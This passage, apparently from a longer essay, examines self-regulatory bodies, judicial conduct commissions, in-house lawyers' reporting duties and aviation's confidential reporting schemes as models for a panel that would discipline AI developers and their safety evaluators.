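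King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that American nuclear companies set up to improve safety. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite researchers who credit the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, but AI developers compete over launch dates, whereas government regulation limited competition among nuclear companies.

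In an article for the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that more effective programmes have impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties, and forums where members can revise the rules. Their members also have somebody to fear, such as a campaigning organisation or a government that threatens to regulate.

### Why an industry investigates too little

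*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) uses a mathematical model to explain why that fear matters. In the model, the members of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) are financial agents, such as brokers, who might cheat their customers. The SRO first chooses how often to investigate and what penalties to impose, aiming to make its members as well off as possible. The brokers then compete for customers by offering contracts. Everyone knows how often the SRO investigates, so customers can work out which contracts would tempt a broker to cheat.

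In a simplified version with invented numbers, a broker makes a trade for a customer that earns 100 half the time and nothing the other half. Only the broker sees the result, so after a good trade he could report that it earned nothing and keep the 100. The SRO investigates a share *p* of the reports that a trade earned nothing. A broker it catches lying has to hand over the 100, and has no other money to lose.

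Cheating after a good trade is therefore worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. To keep him honest, the customer has to promise the broker a bonus of at least that much for a good trade. Since half of trades are good, his average pay is 50 × (1 − *p*). Suppose each investigation costs 20 and customers bear the cost. Half of all trades lead to a report of nothing, so this costs a customer 10*p* on average, which leaves

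50 − 50 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 40*p*

| Reports investigated | Broker's average pay | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 20 |
| 75% | 12.5 | 30 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 |

Customers would like the SRO to investigate every report, while brokers want as few investigations as possible. But nobody will hire the brokers if the customer's gain falls too low. If customers can earn 10 by putting their money elsewhere, the SRO investigates 25 per cent of reports and the brokers keep most of the benefit.

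Competition between brokers doesn't solve this. If a broker offered to work for a bonus of 50 instead of 75, customers would turn him down, because they would know that at this rate of investigation he would gain more by cheating. By controlling enforcement, the brokers as a group earn the kind of profit a cartel earns from fixing prices, even though each competes honestly for business.

Nobody in the example cheats, and a broker who did would lose everything he took if caught. The SRO is lax only in how rarely it investigates. A retired magistrate on its panel could impose the maximum penalty in every case she heard without changing the 25 per cent investigation rate, which the SRO set before any case reached her. Outsiders would need control over the investigation budget to change that rate.

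Now suppose the government will take over if it can do better for customers. It would investigate every report, and each investigation would cost it 40 because its staff know the business less well. Customers would then gain 50 − 20 = 30, and brokers would get nothing beyond their costs. The SRO can prevent the takeover by giving customers 30 itself, so it raises investigations from 25 to 75 per cent and its members keep 12.5. The SRO in the full model also does just enough to make government enforcement unnecessary.

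A less capable government is a weaker threat. If its investigations cost 60 each, customers would gain only 20 from a takeover, and the SRO could stop at 50 per cent. Thomas treated the government's trouble hiring AI engineers as an argument for self-regulation, but in the model it is also a reason to expect the industry to regulate itself badly. So an agency would need some good test engineers of its own, even if it hoped never to use them.

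The brokers also have to believe the threat. Suppose they think the government would step in with probability *t*. If they stay at 25 per cent, they get 37.5 when it does nothing and 0 when it acts, which averages 37.5 × (1 − *t*). With the more capable government, investigating 75 per cent of reports gives them a certain 12.5, so they prefer to stay at 25 per cent unless *t* is above two-thirds. The White House's AI task force has promised not to tolerate irresponsible companies, but SAFA would start without even a formal overseer, and developers who think there is a 50 per cent chance that the task force means what it says would still take the risk.

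The model fits AI developers imperfectly. A broker's customers can take their money elsewhere, which kept investigations at 25 per cent even without a government. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose AI the attackers used, so it would have no business to withdraw. An AI body that cared only about its members might have no reason to investigate at all if most of the people at risk were not their customers. But large business customers might insist on tests, and the developers' staff may care about safety, whereas the brokers in the model don't care about honesty.

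### FINRA and the brokers it regulates

FINRA differs from the SRO in the model because its members don't fully control it. Public governors hold a majority on its board, and member firms elect only seven of the industry governors, with seats set aside for small, medium-sized and large firms. The board oversees the budget, so people from outside the industry have a say in how often FINRA investigates, although the industry's fees pay for much of the work.

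FINRA's disciplinary panels, unlike its board, normally have an industry majority. Enforcement staff bring the case before a panel of three, which decides by majority vote. The chair is a lawyer whom FINRA employs in an office separate from its enforcement staff, and the other two members are normally current or retired members of the securities industry. These two can outvote the chair, whereas on most British medical tribunals the outsiders can outvote the doctor. An AI body that copied FINRA would have an outside majority on its board but an industry majority on the panel judging the safety lead.

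A broker who loses can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, where people from outside the industry have a narrow majority, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC also inspects FINRA's work and can bring its own cases against brokers. The panels decide only a minority of cases because most defendants settle with the enforcement staff first.

The odd-eighths scandal best illustrates the model, although it involved FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Two academic economists noticed from trading data that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding the price quotes that would have narrowed their margins. The SEC investigated, and in 1996 it censured the association for failing to enforce its own rules. In the settlement, the association agreed to spend another $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

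This looks like the move from 25 to 75 per cent, except that it came after the SEC had acted, while in the model the threat alone is enough. The SEC had supervised the association for decades, so a formal overseer evidently doesn't guarantee much enforcement if the industry thinks the overseer isn't watching. The economists could not compel evidence, but anyone could study market prices. Outsiders have no similar record of how long AI companies test their models.

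*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses FINRA's public database of all registered advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and those with an earlier offence were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one. Around half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

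So perhaps 28% of offenders were out of the industry a year later. A penalty that other employers can undo so easily might well be too small to change anyone's decision in the evaluators' game. We can't tell from the same study whether FINRA investigates too rarely, because nobody knows how much misconduct FINRA misses. Repeat offending could equally come from penalties that are too light or from firms that care more about sales than about an adviser's record.

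FINRA's public database is still worth copying. It at least lets employers and customers find out about an adviser's bad record. An AI panel could publish its findings against companies and managers in the same way, with fewer details about junior staff. The manager who shortened the tests might then have to explain the finding at his next job interview.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a closer example than FINRA of outsiders applying rules that one company wrote. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, and none works for Meta. Users can appeal Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up once they have exhausted Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases. The board applies Meta's content rules and stated values, and considers human rights standards.

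A ruling by Meta's Oversight Board on an individual post binds Meta, which has seven days to restore or remove the post unless doing so would break the law. The board can therefore overrule the company that wrote the rules, and it did so in 14 of its first 20 decisions. But users had sent it more than a million appeals by the end of 2021, so it ruled on a tiny fraction of the decisions they disputed. It also can't fine the company or discipline the manager responsible for a bad decision.

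Everything else the board tells Meta is advice. The board can recommend that Meta change a rule or enforce it differently. Meta has to respond publicly, normally within 60 days, but may refuse. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. The equivalent for an AI panel would be a company that withdrew one badly tested model but kept the schedule that led to the poor testing.

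The board has made more than 300 recommendations and reports that Meta has acted on roughly three-quarters of them. That is a respectable figure for advice that nobody can enforce, but it is hard to interpret. Meta's response categories include partial changes and work it says it was already doing, and a favourable count can mix promises with finished changes. The count also gives a recommendation to translate the rules into another language the same weight as one that would cost Meta advertising revenue. An AI panel that wanted a more informative record could count only completed changes and list refusals separately.

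Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The company can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, and the trustees can't remove a member because of how she voted. This protects individual members better than an annual grant would. But Meta still decides whether to add more money when the trust runs low, so members have some reason to worry about the board's future.

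The board also depends on Meta for evidence. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it sent the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven of them. Later that year, documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had copied before leaving the company revealed how a programme called cross-check gave prominent users special treatment. The board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. Although the board had a guaranteed budget and the power to issue binding rulings, it still learned important facts from Haugen's documents.

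In the Trump case the board upheld the original suspension but objected that Facebook had made it indefinite, a penalty that its own rules did not provide for. Facebook replaced it with a two-year suspension. Outsiders can thus hold a company to the code it wrote, but they have much less power when the company changes the code. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Three months later the board criticised the changes as hasty and recommended that Meta assess their effects on human rights, but Meta was free to decline.

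## Whether outside discipline weakens independent judgement

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions. A panel for AI developers might also have to judge a developer's safety lead, and fear of the panel could change her opinion of a model. Judges, company lawyers, engineers, compliance officers and pilots have faced versions of this problem for decades, because they all have to use their own judgement and most of them answer to someone outside their organisation for misconduct.

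### California's judges

Every American state has a commission that investigates complaints about judges. California set up the first one in 1960 and gave judges five of its nine seats, lawyers two and the public two. The Los Angeles Times' editorial *A Less-Than-Stellar Start* said it had become "clubby, secretive and ineffective" by the 1990s. In 1994 voters enlarged it to eleven members and gave the public six of the seats. The same vote opened hearings to the public in all cases with formal charges, according to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Mandate & Legislative History*. The vote also let the commission censure or remove judges, a power that had belonged to the state's supreme court.

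No single office chooses a majority of the members of the California Commission on Judicial Performance. The state constitution divides the appointments, according to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The governor appoints two lawyers and two members of the public, and the state supreme court appoints the three judges. A Senate committee and the Speaker of the Assembly each appoint two more members of the public.

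If outsiders were much stricter than judges, discipline should have jumped after the change took effect in 1995. The yearly counts in the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Summary of Discipline Statistics 1990–1999* (2016) add up as follows:

| | 1990–94 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of discipline | 234 | 265 |
| Cases a year per 1,000 judges | 29.9 | 32.8 |

The rate of discipline rose by about 10 per cent, but it varied between 22 and 40 from year to year during the decade, so a rise of this size could easily be chance. The counts also give the same weight to a private letter and a removal from office, so they would not show a shift towards harsher penalties. On this evidence, the public majority did not severely intimidate the judges or greatly change the commission. Similarly, adding more outsiders had no clear effect on American medical boards.

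The same statistics are more informative about who makes useful complaints.

| Source | Share of all complaints | Share of complaints that led to discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Litigants, their families and friends | 78.9% | 34.7% |
| Lawyers | 7.6% | 29.9% |
| Judges and court staff | 1.6% | 8.1% |

Complaints from judges and court staff were more than ten times as likely to lead to discipline as complaints from litigants. People who work in a court see more than litigants do, and can tell a rude or biased judge from one who merely ruled against a litigant. An AI panel would probably depend on insiders too. If junior testers became afraid to complain, many complaints from the public would not make up for losing theirs.

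### Wrong rulings and misconduct

Most people who complain about a judge want a different ruling. In 2025 the California commission disciplined judges in 34 cases and closed 1,683 complaints without an inquiry. A substantial percentage of the closed complaints alleged a legal error or objected to a decision, according to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Active & Former Judges*. Colorado's commission referred 31 of 473 complaints for further action after screening, and most of the complaints concerned rulings, according to Colorado Politics' *Judicial discipline commission reports increased transparency, increased submissions* (2026). Complaints that challenge a decision also tend to fail early in Canada, according to So's *Complaints against judges cited decisions, alleged bias* (2026).

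The California Supreme Court set the state's rule for separating legal error from judicial misconduct in *Oberholzer v. Commission on Judicial Performance* (1999). Richard Oberholzer, a county judge, had dismissed a child-abuse case after the prosecutors said they weren't ready and refused to start the trial. An appeal court had reversed him for a similar dismissal in 1990, and the prosecutor reminded him of it in court. The commission sent him a confidential letter of strong disapproval.

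The court ordered the commission to withdraw the letter. It held that a judge must be free "to make an incorrect ruling, believing it to be correct". The commission may punish a legal error only if clear and convincing evidence shows something worse, such as bias, bad faith, abuse of authority or intentional disregard of the law.

Justice Kathryn Werdegar agreed with the result but would have protected judges more. She would have made the commission drop a case once the ruling turned out to have reasonably arguable merit, unless there was separate evidence of a bad motive. The difference could be large for a safety lead who approves a model because she thinks a worrying test result was a fluke, and turns out to be wrong. A panel could still investigate why she thought so under the majority's rule, but under Werdegar's it would have to stop as soon as she gave a defensible technical reason.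 I suspect most evaluators would prefer Werdegar's rule, but it would also help managers who are good at inventing defensible reasons.

The hypothetical sign-off case is easier under either rule, because signing a form you know to be incomplete is a false statement, not a disputed judgement. Honest errors are harder to deal with in AI development than in courts, where a litigant can appeal against a wrong ruling, because nobody hears an appeal against a wrong safety evaluation before the model goes on sale. A panel that did not punish honest errors would need outside evaluators to catch them.

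Shortly before, in 1998, California's commission had itself charged an appeal judge, Anthony Kline, with misconduct over the content of a dissent. He had refused to follow a state supreme court precedent that let parties who settled a lawsuit after the verdict have the judgment erased. He gave his reasons and promised to comply if the higher court ordered him to. The American Bar Association urged the commission to drop the case, according to McCarthy's *Judge faces discipline for opinion* (1998). State legislators passed a bill to bar discipline based solely on one decision, and the Los Angeles Times' *Safeguard for the State Bench* urged the governor to sign it.

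The California Commission on Judicial Performance dropped the charges against Justice J. Anthony Kline by 8 votes to 1 in August 1999. Its decision, *Inquiry Concerning Justice J. Anthony Kline* (1999), relies on the Oberholzer rule, but that may not be why the commission dropped the charges. Six of the eleven members had changed since the charges were brought, and the new governor, who appointed two of them, had once worked with Kline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judicial Watchdog Panel Signals Kline Case Shift*. The commission had also halted his hearing three weeks before the court announced the rule. Judges have some reason to write blander dissents if their careers depend on who won the last election.

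The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Curbs Power of Judicial Watchdog* quotes a judge who said there was "a lot of fear of the commission" and asked to stay anonymous so as not to antagonise it. The remark supports the view that outside discipline threatens independent judgement, but one judge's fear doesn't establish that any judge ruled differently because of it.

The commission disciplined judges less often in the following decade, and its private warnings fell by half (Green, *Private warnings to state judges down by half*, 2012). The Oberholzer decision may have contributed, since it classed advisory letters as discipline, but the commission warned that its data cannot establish the cause (quoted in Gray, *Report analyzes discipline of California trial judges, 1990-2009*, 2012). More recent critics have accused the commission of doing too little. A state audit in 2019 found that weak oversight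 had given misconduct a chance to persist, and the commission now reviews a year's closed investigations for quality (California State Auditor, *Report 2016-137 Recommendation 6 Responses*, 2021). In 2025 it publicly disciplined 13 judges, compared with 17 in the previous three years combined (Daily Journal, *Judicial watchdog signals tougher stance as retirements no longer shield judges*, 2026).

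### What happened when voters punished a sentence

The best evidence on judges' behaviour comes from a case in which the commission chose not to discipline a judge. In 2016 Judge Aaron Persky sentenced Brock Turner, a former Stanford swimmer, to six months in jail for sexual assault. The commission received thousands of complaints and petitions about the sentence, according to KQED's *Panel Finds No Grounds to Punish Judge*. It found no clear and convincing evidence of bias, and participating members voted unanimously to close the case, WTVR (2016) reported. Voters recalled Persky in 2018.

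The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso studied how other judges reacted to the recall campaign. Their working paper, *A Silent Corrupting Force?* (2020), looks for sudden changes around the campaign's main events in more than 22,000 sentences from six California counties. The published version, *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections* (2022), reports a large jump in the severity of sentences, though none of the defendants had anything to do with Turner. News coverage alone may have hardened some judges' views, but these judges had their own elections to think about, and such a sudden jump looks a lot like fear of losing them.

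The commission, which has a public majority, took no action over an unpopular but lawful sentence, while the threat of a recall seems to have changed sentences across several counties. This suggests that an AI panel's rules about what it may punish could matter more to safety teams than how many outsiders sit on it. If the panel punished a safety lead whenever a model she approved caused harm, leads at other companies would probably become stricter. Some people would welcome that, but those leads would be reacting to the last scandal rather than to evidence about the model they were testing.

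Judges are also unusually well placed to resist pressure. A litigant cannot fire a judge, and a California judge keeps her salary even when she rules against the state, which pays it. A safety lead would face pressure from both the panel and her manager, and the manager can end her job much faster than the panel could.

### The Supreme Court's code without a panel

On 13 November 2023, the nine justices of the US Supreme Court published a code of conduct they had written for themselves. Journalists had reported that Justice Clarence Thomas had accepted luxury travel from a rich friend without disclosing it. In the code's introduction, the justices blamed the lack of a written code for the "misunderstanding" that they considered themselves free of ethics rules.

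The code creates no body to receive or investigate complaints, and each justice decides whether to withdraw from a case. In 2024 members of Congress asked Justice Samuel Alito to withdraw from cases connected with the 2020 election, after newspapers reported that flags associated with efforts to overturn the result had flown at his homes. He replied that the code did not require him to withdraw, and nobody else ruled on whether he was right.

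Justice Elena Kagan suggested that summer that the chief justice appoint a committee of experienced judges to examine alleged breaches. She thought it would also help unfairly accused justices, which is a version of the protective view. Alito had argued earlier that the Constitution gives Congress no authority to regulate the court, and Congress could use a panel it controlled to punish justices for unpopular decisions. Kagan's committee would not give Congress that power, because judges would staff it.

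The absence of a conduct panel does little harm to the independence of US Supreme Court justices, because they have their jobs for life and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. Having no panel would not make a safety lead at an AI developer more independent, because she would still have a manager, a launch date and perhaps a bonus to consider.

### Poland's disciplinary chamber

Poland's system for disciplining judges shows how badly outside discipline can go. A 2017 law created a chamber of the country's supreme court to hear disciplinary cases against judges. On 15 July 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in case C-791/19, that the chamber was not sufficiently independent and that the system threatened judges' freedom to decide cases.

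One of the court's concerns was who had chosen the chamber. The president appointed its members from candidates proposed by the National Council of the Judiciary. Judges had previously elected 15 of that council's 25 members, but a reform gave those choices to the lower house of parliament. By the court's count, 23 of the 25 were politicians or their appointees. The chamber began with only new judges, who earned about 40 per cent more than their colleagues in other chambers. It also had lay judges elected by the Senate, so including outsiders evidently did not make it independent.

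The other concern was what the chamber could punish. Polish law defined a disciplinary offence partly as an "obvious and gross" violation of the law, a phrase vague enough to cover a ruling the government disliked. Judges also risked proceedings for referring questions to the EU court. The court accepted that a state may discipline a judge over a decision in quite exceptional cases, for example if she breaks the law deliberately or in bad faith. California's court had adopted a similar rule 22 years earlier.

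The case of the Polish judge Paweł Juszczyszyn illustrates the danger that discipline poses to independent judgement. In 2019 he ordered parliament to disclose who had supported the candidates for the new judicial council. The disciplinary chamber suspended him in February 2020 and cut his pay by 40 per cent. He did not return to work until 2022. Poland abolished the chamber that year, after the EU court had fined the country €1 million a day for failing to suspend the chamber's work.

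California's governor and legislators also appoint most of the commission that disciplines the state's judges, so political appointment alone cannot explain the difference between California and Poland. But California splits the appointments between several offices, and its supreme court was independent enough to overrule the commission. Poland's ruling majority controlled the appointments and, in practice, the prosecutors who brought the charges. The Kline case suggests that California's system is safer than Poland's but still carries some risk.

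Counting punishments would not show whether a panel was disciplining misconduct or punishing independent judgement. *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence* (2024), a study of Türkiye, uses one measure for how far a state removes judges arbitrarily, usually for political reasons, and another for how often it disciplines judges who commit serious misconduct. Anyone monitoring an AI panel would need to separate revoked licences in the same way, because twenty revocations for faked test results would look the same in an annual report as twenty for inconvenient findings.

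An AI panel could easily share both features of the Polish system, with one interested party controlling appointments and a vaguely defined offence. Suppose the White House chose all the members and the code forbade "irresponsible" evaluations. The panel could then judge an evaluator irresponsible either for finding a dangerous flaw in a model the government wanted or for missing it. If the largest developers chose all the members, the panel could use the same rule against anyone who delayed their releases. A narrower offence, such as knowingly stating that tests are complete when they are not, would be much harder for either appointer to misuse.

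### Lawyers inside companies

A company's own lawyer resembles the safety lead more than a judge does, because the company can overrule and dismiss her. But she needs a licence to practise, and the duties that come with it do not depend on her employer. In the United States, some of those duties come from standards the SEC adopted in 2003 (17 CFR Part 205) for lawyers who represent public companies before it. Congress told the SEC to set these standards after the energy company Enron collapsed.

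A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material breach of securities law, or something similar, has to take it up the ladder:

1. She reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it. Unless he reasonably concludes that there was no breach, he must try to get the company to respond properly, and he must tell the lawyer what happened.
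3. If she doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she takes the evidence to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

A company's lawyer may tell the SEC without the company's consent in some circumstances, for example to prevent a breach that would probably cause investors substantial financial harm. The SEC also considered requiring outside lawyers to resign and notify it if the board ignored them. Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted that requirement. People who think outside discipline weakens independent judgement similarly predict fewer candid conversations.

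The ladder supports the protective view in principle, because a lawyer can tell her boss that she has no choice. But the SEC seems to have punished hardly anybody for breaking the rule, and a lawyer who follows it can still lose her job. Sanford Wadler, the general counsel of the laboratory-equipment company Bio-Rad, told its audit committee in 2013 that he suspected bribery in China. The company fired him about four months later. At trial it relied on a poor performance review, but computer records showed that the chief executive had created it a month after the dismissal. A jury awarded Wadler about $11 million, and an appeal court upheld most of it.

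Wadler won his money under laws that protect employees, which a panel's code could not replace. He also had a senior job and the means to sue. A junior tester who lost her job would have fewer savings and no $11 million precedent to cite against her employer.

The Post Office scandal in Britain is harder to reconcile with the view that outside discipline protects independent judgement. From 1999 to 2015 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches, using evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. Many of the lawyers involved were licensed and owed duties to the court throughout, but those duties did not stop the prosecutions.

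They did influence at least one person, the general counsel, Susan Crichton. She had brought in independent investigators, who found problems with Horizon. In a 2013 note, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, wrote, apparently as a criticism, that Crichton had possibly put her integrity as a lawyer above the interests of the business. Crichton left that year. Her licence may have helped her keep to her own judgement, but it gave her no power to make the company follow it.

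The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, later opened more than 20 investigations into solicitors and firms that had worked on Post Office matters. In November 2024 it published guidance for in-house solicitors on how to report wrongdoing and run internal investigations. In it, the SRA reminds them that their client is the organisation, not the manager instructing them. The SRA also wrote guidance for employers, which is sensible because managers may not know what a solicitor's professional rules forbid. In an earlier SRA review, about one in ten in-house solicitors had said that trying to meet their organisation's priorities had compromised their professional obligations.

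An AI company could adopt the reporting ladder without waiting for anyone to license its evaluators. The safety lead would report the cut from six weeks to two to the head of safety, then to the board committee that the White House accord requires. A panel could punish a manager who blocked her. This arrangement would still be weaker than the lawyers', because a solicitor's employer knows that she can lose her profession if she breaks the rules.

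### The BART engineers

In 1971, three engineers at San Francisco's new rail system, the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), were in almost the same position as the safety lead. Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee doubted that the contractor was properly testing the automatic control system planned for BART's trains, and their managers did not act on their warnings. The engineers took their concerns to members of BART's board, and an outside engineer wrote a report that supported them.

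One director made the dispute public. The board backed the managers, and BART fired the three engineers in March 1972 without giving them written reasons. In October, a few weeks after the railway opened, the control system failed to slow a train as it entered Fremont station. The train ran off the end of the track and injured several people.

The engineers sued, and in January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the profession's largest society, filed a friend-of-the-court brief that took no position on the facts. The IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term that she will protect public safety, as her profession's code of ethics requires. An employer that fired her for doing so would therefore break the contract.

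If the court had accepted this, a society's code would have bound an employer that never signed it. But the engineers settled soon afterwards, reportedly for $75,000 between them, so the court never ruled. One difficulty was that they had first denied their involvement to their managers, and their lawyers feared how a jury would react. The IEEE later gave them an award for public service.

The BART case supports the protective view mostly by showing what happens without protection. The engineers had a professional duty, but nobody could enforce it against BART. Their denials suggest why confidential channels matter, since an employee who has to approach directors secretly may later have to explain the secrecy. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 had a similar problem with disappearing messages, whatever the truth about the company's other reasons. A panel with power over the employer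 could at least have asked BART why it dismissed three engineers whose concerns turned out to have merit.

### Compliance officers and the cost of a missed warning

Compliance officers, who check that banks and brokers obey the law, are a good test of the view that outside discipline weakens independent judgement, because regulators sometimes punish them personally for failures elsewhere in the company. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial-crimes office fined Thomas Haider, the former compliance chief of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million. It accused him of failing to cut off outlets that he knew or should have known were involved in fraud. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters.

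Financial regulators rarely penalise compliance officers. FINRA reported in 2022 that it had brought about 440 cases over failures of supervision in the previous four years, and had charged the chief compliance officer in 28 of them. In 18 of those 28 cases, the compliance officer was also the firm's chief executive or president. SEC officials have said that they mainly charge compliance officers who took part in the misconduct, misled investigators or failed wholesale to do their jobs. This is roughly the same as the rule for judges, which spares people who made an honest mistake.

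Fear of personal penalties is more widespread than the penalties themselves. The New York City Bar Association warned in 2020 that worries about personal liability were discouraging people from compliance work. That is plausible, though lawyers who represent compliance officers have an interest in saying so. The evidence is better on how heavy penalties affect companies' warnings. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, examines the reports that banks file when they suspect money laundering. His model predicts that very large fines for missed crimes make banks report payments that are barely suspicious, so the useful reports get lost among them. He found American data consistent with this.

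In a hypothetical example, a bank sees ten payments that each have a 50 per cent chance of being criminal, and another 90 that each have a 5 per cent chance. Investigators have time to check ten reports, and cannot tell beforehand which are strong.

| Fine for a missed crime | Reports filed | Criminal payments reported | Criminal payments investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10 | 5 | 5 |
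| Very large | 100 | 9.5 | About 1 |

With the larger fine, banks file ten times as many reports, but about a fifth as many criminals are caught. Takáts suggests smaller fines and a charge for each report, so that a bank has to think before filing.

A safety team could likewise give its executives too many warnings. If the panel punished an evaluator for every danger she failed to mention, she would mention all of them, and executives might overlook the one serious warning on a long list. A bank can also hire more people to write reports, whereas the evaluator would have to take time away from testing. The panel could reduce the problem by asking her to rank her concerns and judging her on whether she ranked them honestly.

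### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation regulators have tried to get information by promising not to punish. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

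The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if she meets these conditions:

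- She sent NASA a report within ten days of the event, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of fitness to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.

Many American airlines also have programmes in which a committee reviews employees' reports. The FAA, the airline and usually the employees' union each have a representative on the committee, and they must reach a consensus. The committee excludes reports that involve crimes, alcohol, drugs, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. It normally responds to honest mistakes with training or advice.

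In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and protected those who filed them, with exceptions for gross negligence and similar misconduct. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked at the Danish air traffic service, wrote that it received about 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase suggests that controllers had previously left many incidents unreported, although many of the new reports must have concerned minor events, and more reports do not necessarily mean safer flying.

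The protection depends on trust between the parties. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the pilots' union could not agree on its terms. If developers' own security staff could read the reports that safety teams send to an AI panel, the teams would probably soon stop sending them.

Aviation supports one part of the threatening view, that fear of punishment keeps people quiet. It also supports the protective view, because an outside body removed much of that fear. The exceptions let the FAA act against drunk or reckless pilots without frightening other pilots.

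Copying the scheme for AI would take some changes. A pilot values immunity because the FAA could suspend her licence, but a safety lead has no licence to lose unless developers adopt something like Thomas's licensed safety officers. She mainly fears her employer, so the panel would have to forbid the company from punishing her for a report. The exception for deliberate violations would also deny her immunity in the sign-off case, because she knew the tests were incomplete when she signed. A code could instead reduce the sanction for anyone who signs under pressure and reports it within ten days. If she had reported in that time, the panel would have learned about the missing four weeks of tests nearly eight months before the outside researchers found the problem.
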